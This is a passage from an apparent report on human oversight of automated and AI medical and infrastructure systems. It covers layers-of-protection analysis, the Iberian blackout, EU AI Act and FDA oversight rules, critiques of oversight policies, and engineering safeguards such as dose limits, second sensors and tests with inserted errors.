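ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published a 49-member expert panel's findings on the Iberian blackout. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that rapidly reduced their output or disconnected. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's view that ineffective voltage control in Spain was the key problem.

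Ninety seconds is too short for control room operators to receive the alarms, agree on a diagnosis and coordinate a response across two countries. More information would hardly have helped them once the cascade had begun. By then, the grid depended on automatic controls and on how engineers had set them.

Slowing the collapse with more inertia, as many commentators suggested, would not have been enough either. Heavy spinning generators have inertia, which slows changes in the grid's frequency. The panel concluded that even with much more inertia, the Spanish and Portuguese grid would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe's.

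The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) lists "delayed responses" among the causes. A response can be late because a person hesitates or because equipment reacts slowly, so this phrase is weak evidence that quicker operators could have prevented the blackout. People had their best chance to prevent it before 12:32, while they could still change how the grid controlled its voltage. Doctors likewise supervise an implanted defibrillator mainly by choosing its settings beforehand.

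### How much an operator's response is worth

Chemical plants and fuel depots put a number on the protection an operator provides. They use layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA), a method that *LOPA and Human Factors* describes as an order-of-magnitude estimate of risk. An analyst starts with how often something goes wrong that could cause an accident, and multiplies this by the probability that each safeguard fails:

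accidents per year = dangerous events per year × P(safeguard 1 fails) × P(safeguard 2 fails) × …

Suppose a tank begins to overfill once every ten years on average, and an alarm prompts an operator to close a valve. If the operator fails one time in ten, the accident rate falls to one in 100 years. A company that will tolerate only one accident in 10,000 years needs other safeguards to cut the rate another hundredfold, such as an automatic cutoff that fails one time in 100.

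Safety analyses of industrial plants can usually credit an operator with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Chambers (2016), an engineer at the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* that the international standard for these plants allows less than a tenfold reduction for the ordinary control system. British guidance counts the operator's actions as part of that system. An operator can also provide a separate layer of protection, but only under strict conditions.

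The operator's response must be independent of the cause of the problem and of the other safeguards. It must also be complete. Chambers summarises this as "detect – think – do", because companies often claim credit for an operator who detects a hazard without showing that she can stop it. The company must also have records to prove this. HSE rejects a claim for credit if the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, uses equipment that belongs to another safeguard, or has other demands on her time.

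The result depends heavily on whether the safeguards are independent of the initial failure. If the tank overfills because its level gauge sticks, and the operator's alarm uses the same gauge, the alarm will not sound, so the operator's response cannot be counted as a safeguard. The automatic cutoff, if it has its own sensor, reduces the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 accidents a year, which is still ten times the target.

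Equipment also has to keep earning its credit. For a device that can fail without anyone noticing, Chambers gives this approximation:

P(fails when needed) = hidden failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

A cutoff with 0.02 hidden failures a year fails one time in 100 if the company tests it annually. Testing it only every five years raises that to one time in 20 and raises the accident rate in the example from 0.0001 to 0.0005. Human error has no equally simple formula. Chambers asks how a company can show that an operator stays as reliable as she was when first assessed, and offers no easy answer.

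Companies disagree about how much credit to give an operator's response to an alarm. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards*, a 2013 conference presentation, reports that some give none, while others allow up to a hundredfold reduction. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* calls anything above tenfold very optimistic and argues that the response should never be the last safeguard. In the tank example, the plant would need a cutoff that fails one time in 1,000 if it gave no credit, but one that fails one time in ten if it allowed a hundredfold reduction. This range suggests that the numbers reflect company policy more than measurements of operators.

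Even a tenfold reduction in risk is hard to achieve. The nurse in the first section catches 54 of 100 errors, which reduces the risk by a factor of only about 2.2. On many wards she would also fail to meet HSE's conditions, because she has other patients and often checks the machine against the same sensor it uses.

A water company could apply the same method to software that controls chlorine. If a separate analyser raises the alarm and the water stays in a storage tank for three hours, an operator has time to take a sample and close the outlet. If the alarm comes from the same analyser that gave the software a false reading, the company should not count her response as a safeguard, however much time she has.

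Fuel depots began to rely less on operators after an overfilled tank led to a huge explosion at Buncefield, England, in 2005. Chambers notes that before the accident, tank filling relied on operators both to control the process and to catch its errors. Afterwards, depots added an electromechanical safeguard as the final layer of protection. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* records that investigators had recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling.

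The American Institute of Chemical Engineers says companies often blame operators for problems that began with the alarm system, such as nuisance alarms or alarm floods. A company that does this will retrain the operator and leave the alarms unchanged.

### The sectors compared

The table compares typical conditions in each sector, and individual systems can differ widely.

| | Healthcare | Aviation | Road transport | Power | Industry |
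|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | Seconds to days | Seconds to minutes | Often a few seconds | About 90 seconds in 2025, over an hour in 2003 | Often minutes or longer |
| Independent information | The patient, a manual cuff or a blood test, if someone checks | A second sensor and the feel of the aircraft | The view through the windscreen | Raw data and calls from neighbours | Required before an operator earns LOPA credit |
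| Operator training | Strong clinical skills, less practice at taking over from machines | Checklists and simulators, but not for MCAS before the first crash | Special training for test operators, a licence for ordinary drivers | Professional staff, but poor understanding of the grid's condition in 2003 | Site procedures, which HSE wants task analysis to support |
| Systems per person | Often several patients, each with several devices | Usually two pilots for one aircraft | One car per driver, many per remote assistant | A regional grid for a small team | Many alarms for one operator |
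| Safe state | Often none, because treatment must continue | None until landing, but pilots can switch off some automation | A stopped car, if it stops somewhere safe | Only partial, such as cutting off some customers | Often a shutdown |
| Incident reporting | Many reports, but often incomplete and without a cause | Independent investigations under international rules | Detailed investigations of selected crashes | Public investigations of major blackouts | Investigations of major accidents, and official review of some LOPA studies |

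Healthcare fares worst of these sectors on the number of systems each person oversees and the lack of a safe state. An airline assigns two trained people to one aircraft, while a hospital may assign one nurse to several patients whose treatment she can't safely stop. But the nurse can walk over and examine the patient, an advantage that control-room operators and technicians in remote monitoring centres don't have.

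Of the practices in these other sectors, healthcare could most easily copy incident reporting. European rules classify grid failures by severity, and TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that the highest rating automatically met the threshold for an investigation. Experts from two unaffected grid operators chaired the panel. By contrast, despite the many reports about the TruDi navigation system, it is still unclear whether AI injured anyone.

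### What carries over to learned models

MCAS, FirstEnergy's alarms and the Buncefield tank involved conventional automation, so they are weak evidence of how often learned models fail but better evidence of how people respond to automation. A pilot with six alerts has the same trouble deciding what to do first whether a fixed rule or a learned model set them off. The Uber operator's complacency also resembles what researchers have found among people who monitor conventional automation in ships, aircraft and factories.

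Checklists work less well for AI systems. Pilots have a procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself because engineers could foresee that failure. Nobody could list every way a learned model might misclassify a person with a bicycle, so its overseer often has to recognise an error that no one has described.

LOPA's arithmetic also becomes less reliable, because it works best for parts that fail at random and at a known rate, such as a valve that sticks once in 50 years. Uber's software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, so every car running the same version was liable to fail whenever that situation arose. A learned model's error rate can also drift, so last year's figure is a poor basis for this year's calculation. The independence rule does not depend on an error rate, so it still applies unchanged.

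## What laws and official guidance ask of human overseers

The main EU and US rules on AI in healthcare cover whether an overseer has the means to check and correct a system, but not how many of its errors she catches. They are less demanding than the requirements for chemical plants, which can count an operator as a safeguard only if they have records showing she can do the job.

### What the EU asks of manufacturers and hospitals

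The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider (usually the manufacturer) must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
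- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

This list covers noticing, judging and acting. But Article 14 does not mention how much time the overseer needs or whether they have evidence from a second source. Suppose a manufacturer gives a nurse a clear display, a manual and an override button. If the display and the program rely on the same faulty blood pressure sensor, she still can't see the error. A regulator could reasonably decide that nobody can oversee such a system effectively, but the manufacturer could reply that it supplied everything on the list.

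Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection, since wrong advice misled physicians in the 2025 trial described earlier despite their training in AI. The blood pressure pump needs a manual mode as well as a stop button.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It does not require a person to approve each decision, so a closed-loop insulin pump could comply. Oversight is meant to reduce risks, particularly those that remain after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements, so a manufacturer cannot rely on a nurse's supervision to make up for an unsound product.

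The hospital is a "deployer" under the Act. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the 2024 text, requires it to follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

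A hospital that names a nurse as overseer but doesn't let her change a dose would probably breach Article 26's requirement that overseers have authority. The requirement that they have support is vaguer. The article lets hospitals organise their own staff and doesn't limit how many patients or alarms one overseer can have.

### When the EU duties reach medical devices

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Both articles will apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI that serves as a safety component in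 road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Some AI in medical devices will remain outside these duties. AI counts as high-risk only if it is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if the device requires assessment by an outside body. The Omnibus clarifies that AI which only adds convenience or efficiency has no safety function. Such AI can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger someone, as the failure of a dosing program would.

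Older products get a long exemption. For example, a manufacturer that first sells a dosing program in the EU in May 2028 can still sell the same model in 2031 without meeting Article 14, unless it has significantly changed the design since August 2028. This spares manufacturers from redesigning products already in use, but it also gives them a reason to leave ageing designs unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

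Article 14 may also end up narrower for medical devices than written. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where other EU product laws already give equal or better protection. It can then limit some of the AI Act's requirements for those products, including Article 14, provided that overall protection does not fall. It cannot limit the hospital's duties under Article 26 in this way.

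Hospitals must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who use AI, but under the Omnibus they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### How a clinician's review can keep the FDA out

In the US, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software that made it. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

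Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software must meet all the criteria in the law to qualify. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from sensors or diagnostic tests. It must work with medical information and support or make recommendations to a health professional. It must also let her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

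Many AI-IoT systems are therefore devices, no matter how easy they are to review. For example, a program that analyses the waveform from a heart monitor is a device because the waveform is a sensor signal. The review criterion matters more for software that uses information already in a patient's record.

To make review possible, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe its intended use and patients, the inputs it needs, and how its makers developed and validated the algorithm, according to Frier Levitt. This information helps a doctor judge whether the software suits her patient, but not whether someone entered today's laboratory result in the wrong record.

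The FDA now considers urgency under the same criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that software for time-critical decisions may fail the criterion because it may not allow an independent review. This is sensible, since a clinician with two minutes to act can't study how a model was validated. However, Covington notes that the FDA still has not explained which decisions are time-critical. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

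Software that recommended treatments previously had to give a list of options to avoid regulation. Under the 2026 guidance, according to Hooper Lundy, the FDA won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, provided it meets the other criteria. By Chiodo and colleagues' reasoning, a doctor who can only accept or refuse one proposal is a trivial monitor. But adding bad options would hardly make her a better monitor, so the change probably matters less than whether she can check the reasons for the recommendation.

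The larger weakness is that the exclusion depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, not on how well they do it. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* gives automation bias as a reason for requiring independent review. Yet in the experiments described earlier, clinicians often accepted wrong advice even when shown an explanation. Software that meets the criteria can reach a hospital without FDA review, so clinicians and the hospital have to catch its errors. Software that doesn't meet the criteria is still legal, but its maker has to follow the rules for medical devices.

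### Two axes for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. It asked for comments by 19 October. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. No device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive, so the paper mainly concerns future products.

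The paper suggests rating each function of a device on two axes, the consequence of relying on a wrong output (from limited to severe) and the degree of autonomy. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* lists four levels of autonomy. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Level of autonomy | Example | What the nurse does |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive | Summarises a patient's overnight readings | Decides whether anything needs doing |
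| Action-directing | Recommends a higher drug dose | Approves or refuses it (human-in-the-loop) |
| Action-taking with a professional's supervision | Changes the dose by itself | Watches and can step in (human-on-the-loop) |
| Fully autonomous | Changes the dose by itself | Does not supervise |

Risk rises with both a function's autonomy and the severity of the harm its errors could cause, so a fully autonomous function whose errors could kill would need the strictest controls. FDA Law Blog compares these two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. On this view, a wrong output from a more autonomous function is more likely to cause harm because there is less oversight.

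Autonomy is only a rough guide to that probability. Automated insulin pumps would rate high for autonomy, yet they improved glucose control in trials. A supervised system may be more dangerous than its rating suggests if the supervisor catches few errors. The paper also discusses evaluating a device in two stages before it reaches patients, first with benchmark tests and then with clinical confirmation. The clinical stage would be a good opportunity to measure how much the supervisor improves safety before the manufacturer counts supervision as a safeguard.

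Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that patients may need stronger protection than clinicians because they have less expertise to recognise an error. That concern is fair for a wrong diagnosis, but it applies less to an insulin dose before exercise, because patients know their own exercise plans better than any clinician.

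The FDA is also studying robotic medical devices that act autonomously or that people operate remotely. Its *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announces a public workshop on these devices on 2 and 3 December 2026. The agency wants to hear from manufacturers, clinicians and patients to help it weigh the devices' benefits and risks.

Autonomous and remotely operated robots pose different problems for an overseer. An autonomous robot may cut before the surgeon can stop it. A surgeon who operates a robot remotely decides every movement herself, but if the camera feed and her commands share a network, she loses both her view and her control when the connection breaks.

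### Advice for plants and utilities

Official advice for industry deals more directly with the overseer's need for independent evidence. In December 2025, the cyber security agencies of the US (CISA) and Australia (ASD's ACSC) published advice for owners and operators of critical infrastructure on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes in plants and utilities. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK also contributed.

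The agencies want operators to limit how far AI controls equipment without a human in the loop. If the AI only makes recommendations, engineers can review them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. In the guidance's fictional example, a program predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, so maintenance staff would have plenty of time to inspect the generator.

AI that controls equipment directly is harder to oversee, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. The agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to determine when a person must make a decision. For example, a water company could require an operator's decision whenever a separate chlorine analyser disagrees with the one the software uses. The agencies also recommend training staff to check AI output with other instruments or their own senses.

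The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, much as Bainbridge argued in 1983. They may also overlook a danger because the AI missed it. The agencies say that involving people in decisions helps maintain their training. It probably helps them interpret the plant's data, but approving recommendations gives them little practice at running the plant by hand.

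Those manual skills matter because the agencies want plants to be able to switch AI-enabled processes back to conventional automation or manual control. Plants should also set performance limits below which they stop using the AI.

The guidance's firmest warning is about large language models, which can invent plausible but false information. It says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It is less restrictive about predictive models trained on sensor data, which plants may use to detect equipment faults, and it places language models mostly in business systems. This distinction is sound because an operator who reads a fluent but false explanation may see no reason to check a gauge.

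The agencies also state that humans are ultimately responsible for safety. But this can make people responsible for preventing accidents they are unable to prevent, which critics of oversight policies object to.

### Green's argument against oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). His argument runs roughly as follows:

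1. The policies allow governments to use algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably provide the oversight that the policies expect. They follow wrong advice, reject correct advice and struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is.
3. The oversight therefore does not prevent the harms that justified requiring it.
4. Because the policies seem to deal with those harms, they make flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable.
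5. They also let agencies and vendors shift blame to the overseer, although she neither built the algorithm nor chose to use it.

Green concludes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency adopts the algorithm.

Good evidence, including the heart-sound and mammography experiments, supports the claim that people oversee algorithms badly, but the claim is too general for some medical settings, where staff can quickly check the system's output. A nurse can check a blood pressure reading with a cuff in a minute, while an official who predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may wait years to learn whether she was right.

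The claim that oversight makes flawed algorithms acceptable is harder to prove, because it depends on whether institutions would have rejected those algorithms without oversight. The US exclusion for decision-support software supports the claim fairly well, since a clinician's presumed ability to review the software helps to exempt it from regulation. Article 14 of the AI Act supports it less well, because it adds oversight to other requirements. It would be stronger evidence if regulators began to accept weak products because a nurse was monitoring them.

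### When the operator takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame can shift to its operator, which protects the system's reputation at the operator's expense. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear plant. A light led the operators to believe that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Another is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the pilots had to take over when the autopilot disconnected. Elish argues that public accounts of both accidents focused on human error and paid too little attention to how the system had shaped the operators' choices.

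The Uber crash in Tempe shows unequal legal consequences more clearly. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime. They later charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly to blame for looking at her phone, but Uber had weakened several of its own safeguards.

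Elish's cases show that operators can take too much of the blame, but not how often this happens. After the 737 MAX crashes, much of the criticism fell instead on Boeing and the regulator that had approved its design.

### Testing whether an overseer is good enough

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further than Green and claims that there is no evidence that human oversight works. That is too strong, because oversight works in some conditions. The Lion Air crew on the flight before the crash stopped MCAS, and the AI's false marks on brain scans did not seem to sway very experienced readers. A hospital can try to create conditions in which oversight works and test whether it has succeeded.

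A hospital could give nurses simulated cases that include known errors, and count both the errors they catch and the correct recommendations they reject. To be 95% confident that a nurse catches at least 90% of a certain kind of error, the hospital would need to see her catch 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46 if she missed one. Such a test is practical for a common error, but not for every possible fault.

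Boeing's simulator test left out the other alerts that came with the real fault, so it gave little evidence of how a crew would cope. Nurses who know they are taking a test will also be more alert than nurses near the end of a night shift.

Regulators would face similar problems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises automation bias or understands a system's limits well enough, and testing for compliance is likely to be complex. Oversight can be tested in principle, but for now that does not justify the many arrangements that nobody has tested. Green would probably agree, since he also wants evidence before an agency relies on an overseer.

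### Someone to answer for a decision

Human oversight can also be useful for reasons other than catching errors. If a nurse stops 54 of 100 wrong doses, the patients who receive the other 46 still need someone to explain what happened, listen to their objections and arrange treatment. A patient may also want to discuss a correct recommendation with someone who can consider her preferences, such as a treatment with fewer side effects.

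The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A reviewer can then correct an unjust decision, even if she would have missed the error during a busy shift.

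Naming a person achieves this only if she has some control over what she answers for. A nurse who can't see the raw readings or change the dose can't properly explain the decision, and making her sign for it would turn her into what Elish calls a crumple zone. She can answer for whether she followed up a conflicting cuff reading. A manager should answer for how many patients she had to watch, and the manufacturer for a known sensor fault it didn't disclose.

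A person can be accountable for a decision without approving it at the moment it takes effect. Nobody could approve an implanted defibrillator's shock in time, but the doctor who chose its settings can explain them to the patient and change them afterwards. Hospitals should therefore keep accountability separate from error prevention when they calculate risk, because the patient can use a signature on a wrong dose to find out whom to ask about it, but the signature doesn't reduce the harm.

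## Safeguards that work when the overseer misses the error

Engineers can build a pump that blocks a wrong dose even if a nurse misses the error and approves it. These safeguards can also fail, sometimes because of the same fault that caused the program's error.

### Limits on dose and movement

If the dosing program's output exceeds a hard limit, the pump delivers the limit instead, or holds its current rate and sounds an alarm. The limit should be separate from the program so that an error in the program cannot change it.

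A dose limit has to be high enough for the patients who need the most drug. Suppose one patient needs 8 mL of drug solution an hour, but the sickest patients need 20. If the limit is 20, a faulty program could still give the first patient two and a half times her dose.

Limiting how fast the dose can rise would give the nurse time to notice an error. If the program can add only 1 mL/h every 10 minutes, it needs about two hours to go from 8 to 20 mL/h. But the limit would also delay treatment if the patient's blood pressure collapsed, so the nurse must be able to exceed it by hand.

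These limits do not protect a patient from too little of a drug or from a wrong dose within the permitted range. Many hospital pumps already have limits for each drug, but these can fail if someone selects the wrong drug or enters the wrong body weight.

A surgical robot can likewise stop an instrument from crossing a boundary the surgeon has drawn on a scan. If the navigation system shows the instrument in the wrong place, the boundary will be wrong too. A mechanical stop on the robot's arm does not depend on navigation, but it can't follow the shape of an artery.

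### A second sensor of a different kind

Intensive care patients often have an arterial line, a thin tube that connects an artery to a pressure sensor beside the bed. If someone lowers the bed by 27 cm and leaves the sensor on its pole, the reading will be about 20 mmHg too low, and a dosing program would respond by giving more of the drug. A second sensor on the same pole would have the same error, but a cuff on the patient's arm would not.

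The pump could compare the two readings every 15 minutes and stop raising the dose if they differ by more than a set tolerance. Even correct readings differ a little. In the table, this difference is assumed to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg.

| Tolerance | False alarms per patient | Chance that one comparison catches a 20 mmHg error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mmHg | About 6 a day | 73% |
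| 25 mmHg | About 1 every 6 days | 27% |

At the 15 mmHg tolerance, two comparisons would catch the error 93% of the time, if chance affects each one separately.

Boeing's revised MCAS can stop acting when its two sensors disagree, because pilots can fly without it. But the patient still needs the drug when sensors disagree, so someone has to find out which reading is right. A third sensor could settle this by majority vote, unless two of the three share a fault.

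### An independent shutdown

An independent shutdown system has its own sensor, power supply and way of stopping the device. In a drug pump, for example, a separate flow meter could measure how much drug enters the tubing and close a clamp if the amount is too high. This protects against a motor that runs too fast, which a limit in the pump's software may not catch because the rate the software sends to the motor is still correct.

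Many devices also have a watchdog, a timer that the software must keep resetting. If the software freezes, the timer runs out and the device switches to a backup mode. The watchdog does not detect software that calculates the wrong dose but keeps resetting the timer.

A shutdown system, like the cutoffs in chemical plants, needs regular tests to reveal hidden failures. It can also fail at the same time as the device it protects if both run on the same battery. And it can shut the device down when nothing is wrong, which is a serious problem if the patient depends on the treatment.

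### When stopping is unsafe

A patient on a ventilator may be unable to breathe without it, so stopping it could kill her within minutes. If the software that adjusts her breaths fails, the ventilator should sound an alarm and continue at a fixed rate and volume that a clinician has chosen for her. If the whole machine fails, a valve can open to let her breathe room air, but if she can't breathe unaided, a nurse has to ventilate her by hand.

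The fixed settings can also become outdated. A patient whose lungs have worsened since the morning may need more support than the backup settings provide.

The blood pressure pump has a similar problem. Its simplest fallback is to hold the last rate, but this preserves the error if a faulty sensor has already raised the rate from 8 to 11 mL/h. A better fallback is to return to the last rate a nurse confirmed against a cuff reading. Even that rate may no longer be enough, so a nurse still has to come quickly.

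### A model that withholds its advice

Designers can also have a program withhold its recommendation when its estimated uncertainty crosses a threshold, or when the patient's data fall outside the range it was validated on, for example because the patient is a child. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want systems to have a defined way of handling such cases. They also cite a method that reduces automation bias by withholding some recommendations, because clinicians can't follow a wrong recommendation if they don't see it.

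When the AI withholds an answer, someone has to decide the case without its help. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of AI for detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, calls for deciding in advance how to review unusable scans and uncertain outputs.

The withheld cases will often be difficult for people too. In the first section's example, the nurse's review left about 76 errors in 10,000 recommendations. Suppose the program withholds 500 of them, including 60 of its 100 wrong ones. At the nurse's earlier rates, about 47 errors would remain among the other 9,500. If she gets 4% of the withheld cases wrong, the total falls to 67, but if she gets 10% wrong, it rises to 97. In this example, withholding advice reduces errors only if she gets fewer than about 6% of those cases wrong.

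Withholding advice, like showing a confidence level, does not protect against a false reading that looks normal. The screen must also show clearly that no advice is available, or staff may take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

### Monitoring across many patients

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone monitors a system across many cases to decide whether to recalibrate, retrain or redesign it. Systemic oversight can reveal a faulty software update as well as the drift described earlier.

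Suppose nurses override 2% of recommended doses, and a software update raises the rate to 3%. A nurse who reviews 50 recommendations a shift would override one or two in either case, but a hospital whose pumps make 10,000 recommendations a day would see about 300 overrides instead of 200. Chance would rarely change the daily total by more than 30, so the hospital could notice the problem within a day and return to the earlier version of the software.

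This requires knowing which software version each pump is running. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had received software-version updates.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists override rates among the things to monitor, along with missing values, performance across patient groups, and calibration (whether, for example, events given a 20% risk happen about 20% of the time). Override rates are easy to misread because they fall both when a program improves and when nurses stop checking it.

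Averages can hide one bad device. If one pump in 200 delivers 30% too much, the average rises by only 0.15%, so the hospital should compare each pump with the others.

Staff reports are a poor substitute for automatic records. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm and only 4% near misses. Near misses are presumably more common than injuries, so staff probably don't report most of the errors they catch.

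Someone also has to act on the results. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, argues that it is not always clear who is responsible for monitoring and correcting clinical AI. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose giving each measure an accountable person, a threshold for escalation and a planned response, such as restricting the system's use. They present these controls as safeguards that still need testing, because there is little evidence that governance itself reduces harm to patients.

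### What 12 deployment studies did not report

*From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated after hospitals deploy them. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. He draws the stronger conclusion that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent".

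That conclusion goes too far, because a hospital may have a mechanism that researchers did not report. Suppose each of the 12 deployments had a 50% chance of having formal oversight, and researchers described it in only one in ten cases where it existed. Each study would then have a 5% chance of reporting it, and there would be a 54% chance that none of the 12 did.

Yesil does not name the review, so readers cannot easily check what counted as a formal mechanism. He says nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing. This makes the omission somewhat more significant, because the researchers evidently thought doctors' involvement was worth describing. But some studies may have ended soon after launch.

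To establish that oversight was absent, someone would have to check with the hospitals, for example by asking who was responsible, when that person last reviewed the system, and whether anyone had the power to suspend it. The review is reasonable evidence that researchers rarely publish such details, but weak evidence of how many hospitals have no oversight.

### How long faults take to reach a recall

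If a hospital misses a fault, the manufacturer or regulator may find it later and start a recall. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched for recalls of 950 FDA-cleared AI devices and found 182, involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of these recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route. That route does not require prospective testing on people.

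The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. Only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year.

The study counted each combination of a recall number and a device as a separate event, so one fault in several products could count several times. It also had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022, so any recalls of those devices were bound to be early ones, which probably inflates the 43%. But Lee and colleagues left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled recalls, so they may have missed some faults.

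Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, but that does not show that AI caused the errors. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 43 of 903 devices. Recalls affected 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software. The higher rate is relevant to AI-IoT systems because they always include hardware. But hardware has faults of its own, so the difference does not show that AI is more dangerous when it controls a device.

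In that study, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. This figure could overstate the delay in detecting a fault, because the fault may have begun long after authorisation. The Philips heart-monitoring fault described earlier gives a better idea of the delay, since the affected events arrived over two years.

Recalls can also take a long time to resolve. Lee and colleagues found 20 that had been open for more than three years. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with AI devices after losing key staff.

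FDA authorisation is also limited evidence that a device improves patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Other trials may exist that the search could not link to a product, but hospitals may be unable to find them either.

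### Testing oversight with inserted errors

A hospital therefore needs its own evidence about both the program and the people who oversee it. It can begin by running the program on live data without showing clinicians the output, as *Evolution of deep learning* recommends for brain scans. This shows how often the program is wrong under local conditions, but not whether nurses would notice the errors.

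A hospital can test whether nurses catch errors by inserting known errors into their normal work. Airport security does something similar, using software to add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

To test nurses with a wrong dose without endangering a real patient, the hospital could set up a simulated patient on the ward, with a working pump that empties into a container, and add this patient to a nurse's usual workload. A second nurse should stand by in case the test distracts the first from a real patient. Nurses should know that tests take place, but not when.

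The test should put errors into different parts of the system, because a nurse who catches one kind may miss another. If the hospital changes only the recommended dose, the nurse will see a normal blood pressure beside a dose that makes no sense. If it feeds the program a falsely low blood pressure reading, she will see that reading and a dose that fits it.

The hospital should record:

- how many of the inserted errors she notices
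- how many she correctly overrides
- how many correct recommendations she wrongly overrides
- how long each error lasts before her correction takes effect.

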